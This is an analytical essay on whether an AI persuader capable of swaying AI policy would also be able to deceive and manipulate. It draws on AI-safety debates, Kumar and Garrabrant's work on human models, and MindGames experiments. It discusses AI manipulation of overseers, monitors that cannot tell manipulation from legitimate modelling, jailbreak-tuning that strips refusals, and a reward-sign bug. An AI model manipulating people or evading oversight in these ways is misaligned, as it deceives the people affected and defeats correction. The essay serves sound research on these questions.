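# Whether Building an Effective AI Persuader Requires Dangerous Capabilities

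## The objection and its terms

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. A chatbot can answer one person's doubts while other copies of the same model talk to thousands of others. People who worry about advanced AI usually count persuasion among its dangers, but some have also asked whether it could help. Under their proposal, an AI too weak to be dangerous would persuade the public and governments that stronger systems are dangerous, and governments would then restrain the development of those systems.

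The objection is that nobody can build an AI that is both persuasive enough and safe enough. To be that persuasive, it would need a detailed grasp of how people think, which would also let it deceive and manipulate them.

### The search for a task that a weak AI could do

The proposal answers a problem that came up in September 2021, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI safety researcher, debated the difficulty of AI safety on a chat server. Yudkowsky expected that once artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human abilities) becomes possible, a few actors would have it to themselves for three months to two years. After that, too many people would hold code that destroys the world if someone turns up its power. He concluded that somebody in the first group has to use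 an AI to prevent that outcome, and he called such a deed a pivotal act. His usual example was a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that melts every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on. He used the example to indicate how much power the job takes, not to recommend it, and said he wanted the least dangerous task that would still suffice.

Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would turn to that at once, because a narrow theorem-prover seemed much easier to build safely. But he knew of no such task. The next year, in a published list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he claimed flatly that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. He reasoned that people cannot solve the problem now because rivals of about equal ability stand in the way. They would therefore need a system that can do things they could not work out themselves, and such a system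 is not weak. In an example close to the persuasion proposal, he imagined GPT-4 deployed on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. He thought this would be "cool" but would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Ngo had already listed, among possible pivotal acts, arguments, demonstrations or proofs compelling enough to "scare the key global decision-makers into bottlenecking progress", though he expected Yudkowsky to find this insufficient. Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), rejected the search for a single decisive act altogether. Christiano wrote that AI systems that do what their builders intend could reduce the danger in several ways, including by "convincingly demonstrating the risk posed by unaligned AI". He and Ngo were both talking about evidence at least as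 much as eloquence. If an AI helps researchers catch another model cheating in a laboratory test, and officials can inspect the record themselves, the AI may not need to understand officials at all. The persuasion proposal goes further by having the AI itself do the convincing.

The appeal of an AI persuader depends on why governments have done so little about AI safety. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that good safety practices already exist but go unenforced because the people who make AI policy mostly do not believe there is a problem. *Warning shots a theory* adds that politicians can wait for a disaster before acting on most hazards, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, so those who realise this will want to act.

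Both steps are doubtful. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They cite obstacles in the audience: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and see nothing about themselves in the story. An AI would have to succeed where human campaigners have so far failed. Even if people were convinced, they might not act usefully. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even to a consensus about the risk. Holding back powerful AI would require states to coordinate in ways they have often failed to, even when the stakes were plain, and he wrote that COVID had lowered his confidence in humanity's ability to rise to such challenges. Each of these difficulties means that the plan needs more persuasion, which makes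 the objection harder to avoid.

### Definitions

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning rather than informing it. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, through false statements or misleading omissions, to achieve some end. Manipulation and deception overlap but are not the same. A salesman who invents a rival bidder does both, while one who wears down a tired customer with four hours of true statements only manipulates. An AI that persuaded a minister with accurate evidence, including the evidence for the other side, would do neither.

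A human model is any internal representation that an AI uses to predict what people think, want or will do. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term similarly broadly, for anything from a predictor of human approval to an imitation of human thought, and warns that modelling people is close to manipulating them. Theory of mind is the narrower ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. A video site that predicts which clip will keep a viewer watching has a human model, but it need not represent the viewer as believing or wanting anything. A persuader might likewise have learned which sentences tend to persuade people without having learned why.

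Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Earlier work had mostly measured whether language models can change minds. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, measures whether they attempt to persuade people on harmful topics. When the researchers prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to persuade a user to join ISIS, it produced empathic and coercive arguments. This is evidence about the model's propensity, but it doesn't show whether the arguments would have convinced anyone. A refusal wouldn't have shown how persuasive the model could be, either.

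### The objection in three steps

In these terms the objection runs as follows.

1. Persuasion at the scale the plan needs requires deep modelling of human minds.
2. The same modelling is the main ingredient of deception and manipulation.
3. So an AI that persuades well enough for the plan is already dangerous.

The objection draws heavily on Yudkowsky's side of the 2021 conversation. He hoped that humanity might get by with a superintelligence that only engineers nanosystems. He called that regime lethally dangerous, but less dangerous than writing AI code and modelling "human psychology in tremendous detail". He was discussing whether AI could solve the safety problem for its builders, and the objection applies his ranking to persuasion. This is reasonable if a persuader needs to model psychology in tremendous detail, as premise 1 asserts.

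To refute premise 1, someone would have to produce a system that persuades at the required strength but does badly on tests of understanding minds, or whose success plainly comes from something else, such as a large store of relevant facts. Similar surprises have happened before. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AIs far less general than people had expected solved a number of the field's "grand challenges", including chess. In another exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky considered a future language model that could debate a professor of economics and sustain a reasonable position. Yudkowsky answered that if its points were ones it had read on the internet, it could do this without being able to do science, much like a person with a very good memory and a little talent for paraphrase. Sustaining a position against a professor is easier than persuading the professor,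 and Yudkowsky's concession is about science rather than psychology, but it suggests that some competent arguing requires little more than memory and paraphrase.

Premise 2 relies on a comparison with cars. Yudkowsky said that training an AI to drive red cars very well also gives it the ability to drive blue ones, "whether you like it or not". The comparison implies that honest persuasion and manipulation require much the same skills. That is an empirical claim, and two kinds of result would count against the premise. One is an AI that gets better at honest persuasion without getting better at deceit. The other is a finding that deceit depends mainly on other skills, such as keeping a false story consistent for weeks or noticing when somebody is checking.

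In the 2021 debate, Ngo also asked whether training could get a planning system to spend 99% of its time on the problem itself and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. Even if that reply is wrong, Ngo's split is little help with a persuader, because influencing people is the problem it is built to solve. Its builders would have to separate fair influence from unfair influence, which is much harder to do in training than separating engineering from manipulation.

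Step 3 follows from the first two premises only if we also assume that the AI would use its ability against people, or that someone would make it do so, with severe results. A gifted con artist has the main ingredient of deception, and societies cope with con artists. A defender of the proposal can therefore accept that the AI would have the capability and argue about whether it would tend to use it harmfully. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his comparison when he said one could at least ask for a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to. Good evidence that an AI refuses reliably, including under attack, would undermine step 3. So would evidence that an AI with strong social skills does only limited harm when it cannot also plan over long periods or act outside the conversation.

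The evidence on refusals is not encouraging so far, since *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that jailbreak-tuning, which retrains a model to remove its refusals, can get past existing safeguards. Yudkowsky's 2022 list counts a system as potentially lethal if it is smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery and has a two-way channel to them, which the proposal gives its AI by design.

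### How strong a persuader

How much an AI must understand depends on how persuasive it has to be, and the word covers at least four different strengths.

If the AI argues for a view about as well as an ordinary person, the objection fails. A system that paraphrases what it has read could probably do this, and ordinary people can already lie to one another. Running a million copies might change the risk, but not what each copy has to understand. But an AI at this level might add little, because ordinary people have been making these arguments for years.

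An AI that beats experts, such as professional campaigners, is a harder case. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on two studies of how far language models can sway citizens' political views, describes AI as effectively but not extraordinarily persuasive. This may understate what current models can do, since the studies tested an earlier generation. An AI could beat an expert by reading its listener better, which would support premise 1, or by having more facts available, which would count against it. Controlled experiments can distinguish between these two explanations.

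The proposal itself needs an AI able to move national policy. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* (2026) gives a possible example, in which a busy politician's AI convinces them over a month that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The post's author thinks powerful AIs could get most people to do something "slightly crazy" like this. A commenter doubted that "persuasion" was the right word. The author conceded that the AI might not need to be that good at persuasion, since much of its influence would come from trust earned by being useful and from control over what the politician reads. The commenter concluded that the problem was better described as a temptation to defer to a competent adviser.

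If they are right, premise 1 is false for this strength, because an AI could influence policy through its position, without a deep model of minds. The proposal would still fail, as the objection concludes, but for a different reason. The AIs in the post outperform humans at every remote work task and speed up AI research a hundredfold, so they are not weak.

The last case is an AI that can convince almost anyone of anything. The post's example is convincing people that 1 + 1 = 3, which its author expects even very powerful AIs will be neither able nor required to do. For such a system the objection looks sound at every step, since nobody could convince a numerate adult of that by informing their reasoning. But the proposal doesn't require such a system, because its supporters want to spread a claim that they think is true, and evidence can help persuade people of it.

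The remaining dispute is therefore about AIs that beat experts and AIs that move policy, and how far apart the two are. Christiano holds that AI will become very useful, including for safety research, before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Applied to persuasion, his view would leave a range in which a persuader is strong enough to help and still safe to run, while Yudkowsky's view leaves no such range.

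### Whether persuasion is itself dangerous

The objection concerns which capabilities an AI needs to persuade. Whether persuasion is itself dangerous is a separate question. An AI that persuades by piling up facts, without understanding minds, might be incapable of plotting against anyone, but a government could still use it to win public support for a disastrous policy. Persuasion might also require deep modelling of minds and still do little damage, because people resist it or because rival persuaders cancel each other out.

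Opinion on this is split. On the more pessimistic view, highly persuasive AI could change the information environment so much that people lose control of their own future. OpenAI used to grade its models' persuasiveness by level of risk, but dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* argues that attempts to swing elections are less worrying than careless everyday use of AI by governments, platforms and news media, which could damage trust that is already low. Such scepticism does little to help supporters of the proposal. If AI persuasion is too weak to swing an election, it is unlikely to get several governments to restrain an industry. If it is strong enough to do that, someone else could use it to get them to adopt the opposite policy.

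## Theory: from modelling people to manipulating them

Premise 2 of the objection holds that deception and manipulation mainly require the same modelling that a persuader needs. *Thoughts on Human Models* makes a case for something close to this. Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, a research fellow at MIRI, wrote it in 2019 about advanced AI in general. They wanted safety researchers to work more on systems that do not model people at all. They did not discuss persuaders, but much of their argument fits a persuader better than it fits the example they chose.

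### The case against human models

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan after reading the summary. A human model captures the procedures, and might predict very accurately which outcomes people would approve. An AI that optimises hard for predicted approval will tend to find cases where people approve of something they don't really want. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once somebody optimises for it.

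Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its builders test it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting metrics and arguments. If the AI knows about transport but little about people, a design that looks good is decent evidence that it is good. If the AI also knows what its builders like to see, that evidence is weaker, because a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant express this using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The more information a system's outputs share with the human judgement used to check them, the less independent the check is. The two also compare the AI to a student who revises from past exam papers instead of studying the subject, so that as the score rises, the examiner learns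 less from it about what the student knows.

Leaving out human models does not completely remove the problem. Builders who reject designs with visible flaws, adjust the system and try again gradually select for designs whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is weaker because it happens only when the builders debug the system, whereas an AI with a human model can aim at approval every time it produces an answer.

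A persuader's job is to win approval, though aiming for approval would be a fault in a transit planner. The people who review a persuader's arguments for fairness have the same kind of mind as the people it has learned to convince, so an argument that a minister finds irresistible may also work on a reviewer. This would be true even if the AI had no tendency to deceive. A fact-checker can still compare a claim about a laboratory test with the record, however the AI phrases it, but judging whether the AI chose its facts fairly is much harder.

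Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is about bugs. Builders with a correct theory of safe AI might still implement it wrongly, so all the slightly different systems they might build by mistake need to be safe too. Faulty versions of a system that knows little about people will mostly fail in ways that have nothing to do with people. But if the system has a good psychological model, some faulty versions will use it to predict the operators' mistakes, find loopholes the operators have overlooked and hide from them. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

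They also consider a bug that reverses the AI's goal, which seems worse if the goal is about people than if it is about solving puzzles. OpenAI had a bug like this while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and a penalty that kept the output close to ordinary language. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. With both reversed, the model kept writing fluently while optimizing for the lowest ratings. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. The model could do this only because it had learned from the ratings what people disliked.

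Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their arguments as decisive, and they listed several reasons why avoiding human models is hard. Even the task of designing a transit system is difficult to specify without telling the AI something about the people who will use it.

### What "close" means

Kumar and Garrabrant's claim about design space could mean that a small accident turns a system that models people into one that manipulates them. It could also mean that the two kinds of system look so alike internally that nobody can tell which one they have. Garrabrant came to put most weight on the second reading, as he explained to Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021).

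Garrabrant still thought accidents were a risk, but by then he was mainly worried about oversight. He thought that with twenty years of real effort, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about humans. He saw no hope that they could distinguish an AI trying to manipulate its overseer from one modelling the overseer for legitimate reasons. If he is right, builders can enforce a ban on thinking about people, but not a rule that allows such thinking and forbids only manipulation.

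This is a more serious problem for the persuasion proposal than the argument from bugs. Careful engineering can reduce bugs, but the builders of a persuader cannot adopt the one rule that Garrabrant considers enforceable, at least if their AI needs to think about its audience.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight, which he took to include training on adversarial examples, looking inside the network for signs of deception, and checking what the AI would have done in other circumstances. He also argued that avoiding human models would mean giving up much of this oversight. People can give an AI feedback on how it reasons as well as on its answers, but an AI that learns from this feedback also learns about the people who give it. To keep human models out, builders would have to reward results alone, and the AI might then reach its results by an alien process that nobody understands. Garrabrant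 accepted that this was a real danger, but he thought the two dangers were different in kind and that researchers should work on both. Shah thought the approach with human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

Shah's reply gives little reassurance about a persuader, because he was defending human feedback for AIs whose tasks don't otherwise require much knowledge of people. In Bensinger's transcript he suggests, with figures he admits are made up, that feedback on reasoning might multiply by ten the information about humans in a physics AI, but add only about 1% in an AI for sales or marketing. In his view the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task. He agreed with Garrabrant that people should plausibly not build AIs for the tasks that reward human modelling most, because those tasks are close to manipulation, and he favoured steering AI towards physics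 and engineering rather than sales and marketing. Persuading a government is much more like marketing than physics, so he and Garrabrant nearly agree here. But if a persuader is going to model people anyway, concern about human modelling gives its builders little reason to limit how closely they oversee its reasoning.

### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky proposed an AI that works without detailed models of people. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, defines it as an AI that avoids modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists in the tradition of B. F. Skinner, who explained what people and animals do without discussing what goes on in their heads.

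The restriction would address several dangers at once, including an AI that deceives its programmers and an AI whose models of people are so detailed that they can suffer. The genie could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, which Yudkowsky thought would be enough for some pivotal acts. He considered it one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it useless.

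There are two rough designs, both demanding. In the first, the AI detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and handles it with a model from the approved class. Its builders would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was trying to model a human, or anything that humans partly affect, which covers most of the world outside physics. In the second, the AI cannot improve itself, runs on algorithms its builders understand, and is deliberately bad at modelling humans. Human monitors might have to approve each new subject, and Arbital raises the possibility of an AI that requests approval for a new one every second.

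Paul Christiano objected in a comment that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its builders could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He would take that as a sign of a deeper fault that would probably cause trouble in some other way. His objection helps the persuasion proposal, because if he is right, the danger depends on whether the AI is otherwise under control, not on whether it models its audience. An AI that is not under control would be dangerous even if it only knew about steel.

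The genie was not meant to persuade anyone, but the approved class of models allows a limited kind of persuader. A Skinnerian persuader could use only a table of which messages have worked on which groups. Such a table is still a human model in the broad sense, but it involves no theory of mind. Whether something so simple could persuade well enough is a question about premise 1.

### Whether the ability would come back

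Some people doubt that builders could leave manipulation out of a capable AI. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's views, one commenter argued that manipulating people is useful for almost any goal, including earning money, so an AI that can teach itself new skills will tend to teach itself this one. The commenter thought switching off a "manipulate humans" module wouldn't help, because the AI would build a replacement using its general ability to learn. Shah mostly accepted that a science AI somewhat smarter than people would be safer if it knew nothing about them, but he feared that a far more capable one would want resources, study the humans who control those resources, and learn quickly.

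The argument is about AIs that pursue goals over time and choose what to learn. A language model that writes one letter and then starts afresh has little opportunity to do either, so the argument may not apply to a sufficiently limited persuader. It probably does apply to one that runs a campaign for months and adjusts its strategy as it goes.

The same commenter thought working on the AI's motivation was more promising, using a detector that fires when the AI thinks about manipulating someone and makes it drop the thought. The commenter expected that people could build a detector that mostly works, but that a perfect one might be impossible. In an AI built to persuade, the detector would also have to avoid firing during fair persuasion. That requires distinguishing fair persuasion from manipulation, which Garrabrant thinks nobody can do by looking inside the AI.

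A defender of the proposal can answer that turning a language model into a persuader adds little danger, because the model has learned from human text and so already contains the human models in premise 2. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Yudkowsky observed in 2021 that some of the text consists of people modelling other people, so an AI that learns to predict it gets practice in modelling people too.

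I think this would be a good answer if the danger lay in knowledge alone.

A model that can write a novel in which one character deceives another may still be unable to work out what a real stranger believes and plan how to change it. The MindGames experiments test this second ability directly. Training a model to persuade also changes how it uses what it knows. A model trained only to predict text is not rewarded for fooling its reader. When its builders start rewarding it for changing minds, they reward whatever worked, including any tricks they failed to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant warned about this direct pressure towards approval. So even if a persuader needs no forbidden new understanding of people, as its defender claims, its training may still make it more dangerous.

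### Prediction and choice

Another commenter on the 2019 post said the claim about design space sounded like "magical thinking" and gave the example of Taylor, a data scientist at a police department. Taylor wants to train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they don't waste time on the rest. The commenter argued that nobody would tell Taylor to stop on the grounds that the model is too close to one that attempts the perfect crime.

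Taylor's model is harmless because it only outputs a probability. To turn it into a planner of perfect crimes, someone would have to add a search that generates thousands of possible crimes, runs each through the model, and keeps the one that detectives are least likely to solve. A persuader that picks its messages by their predicted effect already does this kind of search over messages. A third commenter located the danger in an AI that searches for an output with a specific effect on humans.

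Let *a(m, x)* be the probability that someone agrees after receiving message *m*, where *x* stands for the facts the persuader has about that person. Let *M* be the set of messages the persuader could send, and *T* the subset that are true.

- A generic persuader sends everyone the same message, the *m* in *M* with the highest average *a(m, x)* over the audience.
- A tailored persuader looks at each person's *x* and sends the *m* in *M* with the highest *a(m, x)* for that person.
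- An honest persuader, generic or tailored, chooses only from *T*.

Taylor's model corresponds to *a(m, x)* without any choice of *m*. The honest and dishonest persuaders make the same predictions and run the same search, but over different sets of messages. Replacing *T* with *M* is a very small change to a program, so Kumar and Garrabrant are right that the two persuaders are close. But this is equally true of the generic persuader, which knows nothing about any individual. Honest and dishonest persuaders are close because both search for agreement, whether or not they have a deeper model of people.

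Tailoring messages using accurate predictions never produces less agreement than sending everyone the same message, because the persuader can still do that. It produces more when different people respond best to different messages. Restricting the choice to true messages never increases agreement and often reduces it, so a persuader that optimizes only for immediate agreement has no reason to limit itself to true messages.

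*T* also defines honesty too broadly, since a true message can deceive by leaving something out. Tailoring makes this easier, because each person sees only the facts that suit the persuader's case.

### An example with three audiences

Suppose an AI is trying to persuade people to support legal limits on advanced AI. Half of its audience worries mainly about work, 30% about national security and 20% about children. It has a true argument for each group, and it could also tell everyone the false story that a laboratory has covered up a fatal accident. The figures are invented, and give the percentage of each group that each message persuades.

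| Message | Work (50%) | Security (30%) | Children (20%) | Whole audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A, about work | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Argument B, about security | 10 | 35 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Argument C, about children | 10 | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| False claim | 40 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

The last column weights each group by its size. For argument A this gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 20%, the highest result for any single true argument. If the AI sends each group the argument aimed at that group, it wins 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 35 + 0.2 × 40 = 33.5%. Knowing which group each person belongs to therefore adds 13.5 percentage points.

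That knowledge is a very limited human model. The AI could get it by asking people what worries them most, and it doesn't need to understand why the answer matters. It also doesn't need to identify every group correctly. If it identifies each group correctly with the same probability *q*, and otherwise sends one of the two wrong arguments, it wins 10 + 23.5*q* percent, which beats argument A alone once *q* is above about 43%.

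The AI can also do without this knowledge by sending everyone all three arguments. If each person responds only to the argument that works best on them, this wins the same 33.5%. Sending more arguments has then replaced modelling people, so premise 1 is false in this case. An AI that sends every relevant true argument doesn't need to predict who will agree, so it needn't run the search that makes a persuader resemble a manipulator. And since everybody receives the same text, one fact-checker can check everything the audience is told. If the text also includes the evidence against legal limits, this is close to informing people, though the 33.5% would probably fall. But an AI can still manipulate people with true statements if it sends enough to wear them down, as a salesman does with a tired customer.

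The false claim wins 35% without tailoring, so lying doesn't require a model of each individual either. A liar who tailors would tell the lie to the people worried about work and send arguments B and C to the other groups, which wins 38.5%. In this example, knowing people's groups adds 3.5 points for a liar and 13.5 for an honest persuader. Premise 2 suggests that human models are especially useful for deceit, but this arithmetic doesn't imply that.

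An AI gains much less by lying when it has several true arguments to use instead. The lie beats argument A by 15 points, but it beats all three true arguments together by only 1.5. Suppose some of the audience find out that the claim is false and then refuse to support the cause at all. If the AI's only alternative is argument A, lying still works better unless more than about 43% of the audience find out. If it can send all three arguments, telling the truth works better once slightly more than 4% find out.

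The example is less reassuring about lies that have to last. A liar who must deceive a government for months needs to anticipate who will check the story, what they already know and how to answer them. A detailed human model would help with all of this. The table covers only one message and one response, so it leaves out sustained deception, where modelling probably matters most.

### When more arguments stop helping

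Sending every argument works as well as tailoring only because the example assumes that people ignore the arguments that don't suit them. An extra argument might hurt. Argument B, about national security, could convince people who worry about work that their country must build advanced AI before its rivals do. If B completely cancelled the effect of A on that half of the audience, sending all three arguments would win only 18.5%, less than A alone. Knowledge of individuals would then matter again, because the AI would need to know who shouldn't receive B.

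Weak arguments can do less obvious damage by making the whole case look weak. If people respond to the average strength of what they hear, all three arguments together win 17.8%, again less than A alone. If each argument instead gets an independent chance to persuade, the three together win 46.1%, far more than the AI could get by sending each person only their best argument. The value of using more arguments therefore depends almost entirely on how people combine them. Experiments that measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes, are relevant to which assumption is closer to the truth.

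Sending every argument also makes the message longer. Suppose that each argument after the first makes some fraction of the audience stop reading, and that those who stop are not persuaded at all. In the example, sending all three arguments still beats sending A alone unless that fraction is above about 23%. But real audiences have more than three concerns. With twenty groups and an argument for each, losing only 5% of the remaining readers at each additional argument would leave 38% at the end. A tailored message stays short however many groups there are, so its advantage over sending every argument grows as the audience becomes more varied.

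Conversation avoids some of this, because a chatbot doesn't have to deliver all its arguments at once. It can wait for the person to raise a doubt, answer it, and stop when they are satisfied. The person's doubts then largely determine which arguments the chatbot uses, so it needs a large stock of answers more than a model of the person. It would need such a model for people who hide their real objection or don't know what it is.

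## Experiments: persuading a target whose beliefs are hidden

MindGames is a conversation game that a persuader can win reliably only by finding out what the other player knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* because most persuasion studies can't show whether the persuader understood its target or just repeated good arguments from its training data.

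The game measures planning theory of mind, which means using a causal understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with associative theory of mind, which only connects cues to the behaviour that usually follows them. Older tests can't tell the two apart. In the classic one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. A model can predict that Sally will look in the basket without attributing a belief to her, just by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

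### How the game works

Each game has three proposals and three attributes. Every proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each attribute, which makes nine facts. The persuader is given all nine and has eight messages to get the target to choose one particular proposal. The target has its own preferences and is missing four of the facts.

In the 2026 paper's example about AI policy, proposals affect three attributes: the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target starts out preferring C. The persuader tells the target that A will speed up development, which the target likes, and that C will reduce safety and control, which counts against C. The target switches to A. If the persuader then adds that B increases both development speed and public trust, the target switches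 to B and the persuader loses.

The table below shows scores for a game like this one. A proposal gains a point for each effect the target likes and loses a point for each effect it dislikes. Effects the target doesn't know about count as zero. The starting scores are invented for the example.

| What the target has heard | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
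| A speeds up development; C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also: B increases speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Disclosing just one of the first two facts would tie A with C, and the program that plays the target in the first experiment keeps its earlier choice when there is a tie. So the persuader has to disclose both facts and then say nothing about B.

In the REVEALED condition, the persuader can see what the target likes and which facts the target already has, so a single well-chosen message can win. In the HIDDEN condition, the persuader can't see these things and has to ask the target about them.

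A persuader that never asks can still get lucky. Of the nine facts, two are needed to win, two spoil the win and five are irrelevant. If the persuader states *n* facts at random, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

(7/9)^*n* × [1 − 2(6/7)^*n* + (5/7)^*n*].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both winning ones. The product peaks at 7.5%, when *n* is 6. Beyond that point, saying more makes the persuader less likely to win, because the spoiling facts become harder to avoid. Moore and colleagues used a slightly stricter baseline, 10%, in their first experiment and 7.5% in the other two.

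### Against a rational bot

In Experiment 1, the target was a program that always picked the proposal with the best score on the facts it had. It accepted the facts it was given, answered questions truthfully, and never offered information unasked. Rhetoric had no effect on it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sorted the persuader's messages into questions and disclosures, and fixed rules determined the rest of the target's behavior.

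The AI persuader was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It played about 200 games in each condition. The researchers compared its results with those of 124 people from the 2025 paper, who had played 202 HIDDEN games and 199 REVEALED ones. In HIDDEN, o3 won 6% of its games, which is no better than chance, and people won 29%. In REVEALED, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. The differences between o3 and people, and between o3's two conditions, were all significant after a Holm correction, which adjusts for testing several hypotheses at once.

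People were not good at this game either. Some never won and others won every time, and Moore and colleagues suspected that many had trouble with the instructions. A player may need to track seventeen pieces of information. Still, people did about as well when they had to discover the target's preferences as when they could read them on the screen, whereas o3 did far worse when it had to discover them.

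The transcripts show o3 making arguments before it learned what the bot valued. In one game that it lost, it spent three messages praising proposal A for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It didn't check whether the bot cared about those things until the fourth message, and the bot turned out to dislike both. A person who won a game about schools began by asking the bot what it was choosing and what it liked. The bot disliked everything on the list, including economic competitiveness, so the person pointed out that its current choice would increase competitiveness and the alternative would reduce it.

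In the 2025 experiments, o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, showed the same habit. It won 78% of its REVEALED games but finished 11 percentage points behind people in HIDDEN. Its first message disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. In about an eighth of its HIDDEN games, it told the bot so much that it could no longer win. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 29% after eight, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and two Llama models did no better in HIDDEN.

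### Against people

In Experiment 2, people replaced the bot as the target. Each target received a set of likes and dislikes and an incomplete list of facts, and earned a dollar for choosing the best proposal according to those assigned values. Moore and colleagues recruited 152 people and collected 413 games. They dropped 47 games that the players didn't finish and 182 in which the target's choice before the conversation didn't fit the assigned values. That left 184 games, and the smallest group, o3 in REVEALED, had 35.

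In Experiment 3 the targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated beforehand from a survey. In REVEALED the persuader could see some of the survey answers. The 79 participants produced 422 games. The researchers dropped 52 unfinished games and 224 in which the target's first choice didn't match the survey, which left 146. The exclusions removed about three quarters of o3's completed games, leaving 23 in HIDDEN and 18 in REVEALED.

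The table gives success rates and the average number of questions and disclosures per game. The first figure in each pair is for o3 and the second for human persuaders.

| Target and condition | Success (%) | Questions | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, HIDDEN | 6 / 29 | 4.7 / 6.1 | 5.3 / 2.5 |
| Bot, REVEALED | 65 / 22 | 3.3 / 3.4 | 4.0 / 2.4 |
| Person with assigned values, HIDDEN | 51 / 34 | 0.4 / 1.6 | 4.4 / 1.9 |
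| Person with assigned values, REVEALED | 66 / 35 | 2.2 / 1.4 | 3.7 / 1.7 |
| Person with own values, HIDDEN | 43 / 37 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 5.1 / 2.6 |
| Person with own values, REVEALED | 94 / 54 | 1.1 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 1.8 |

When the targets were people, o3 almost stopped asking questions in HIDDEN but still persuaded about half of them. Both o3 and the human persuaders did better than chance in HIDDEN, and this result held in every check.

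The comparisons between o3 and human persuaders are less secure. In the main analysis, o3's lead in HIDDEN was not significant in either experiment. Its lead in REVEALED was significant in one experiment but narrowly missed significance after correction in Experiment 3 (p = 0.051). When the researchers restored the games with mismatched first choices, o3's leads in both conditions of Experiment 3 became clearly significant.

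The increase from 43% to 94% reflects 10 wins in 23 games versus 17 in 18. It was significant in the main analysis, even after correction, but not when the excluded games were included (p = 0.127). Some targets in those games may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start, which would make the difference harder to detect. In Experiment 3, the finding that o3 gained more than people did from seeing the target's mental state failed both checks. In Experiment 2, neither o3 nor the human persuaders gained significantly from seeing it.

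### Why people were easier to persuade

Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have done given each conversation with a person. In the HIDDEN games of Experiment 2, o3 persuaded people 51% of the time but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. Human persuaders succeeded with people 34% of the time and would also have persuaded the bot 2% of the time.

This gap doesn't mean that people were gullible. In Experiment 2, the targets made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, and a better one in 19%. When two proposals tie, the bot sticks with its first choice, while people may have gone along with the persuader. People also volunteered what they wanted, for example by asking which option was best for the environment, so o3 needed to ask less.

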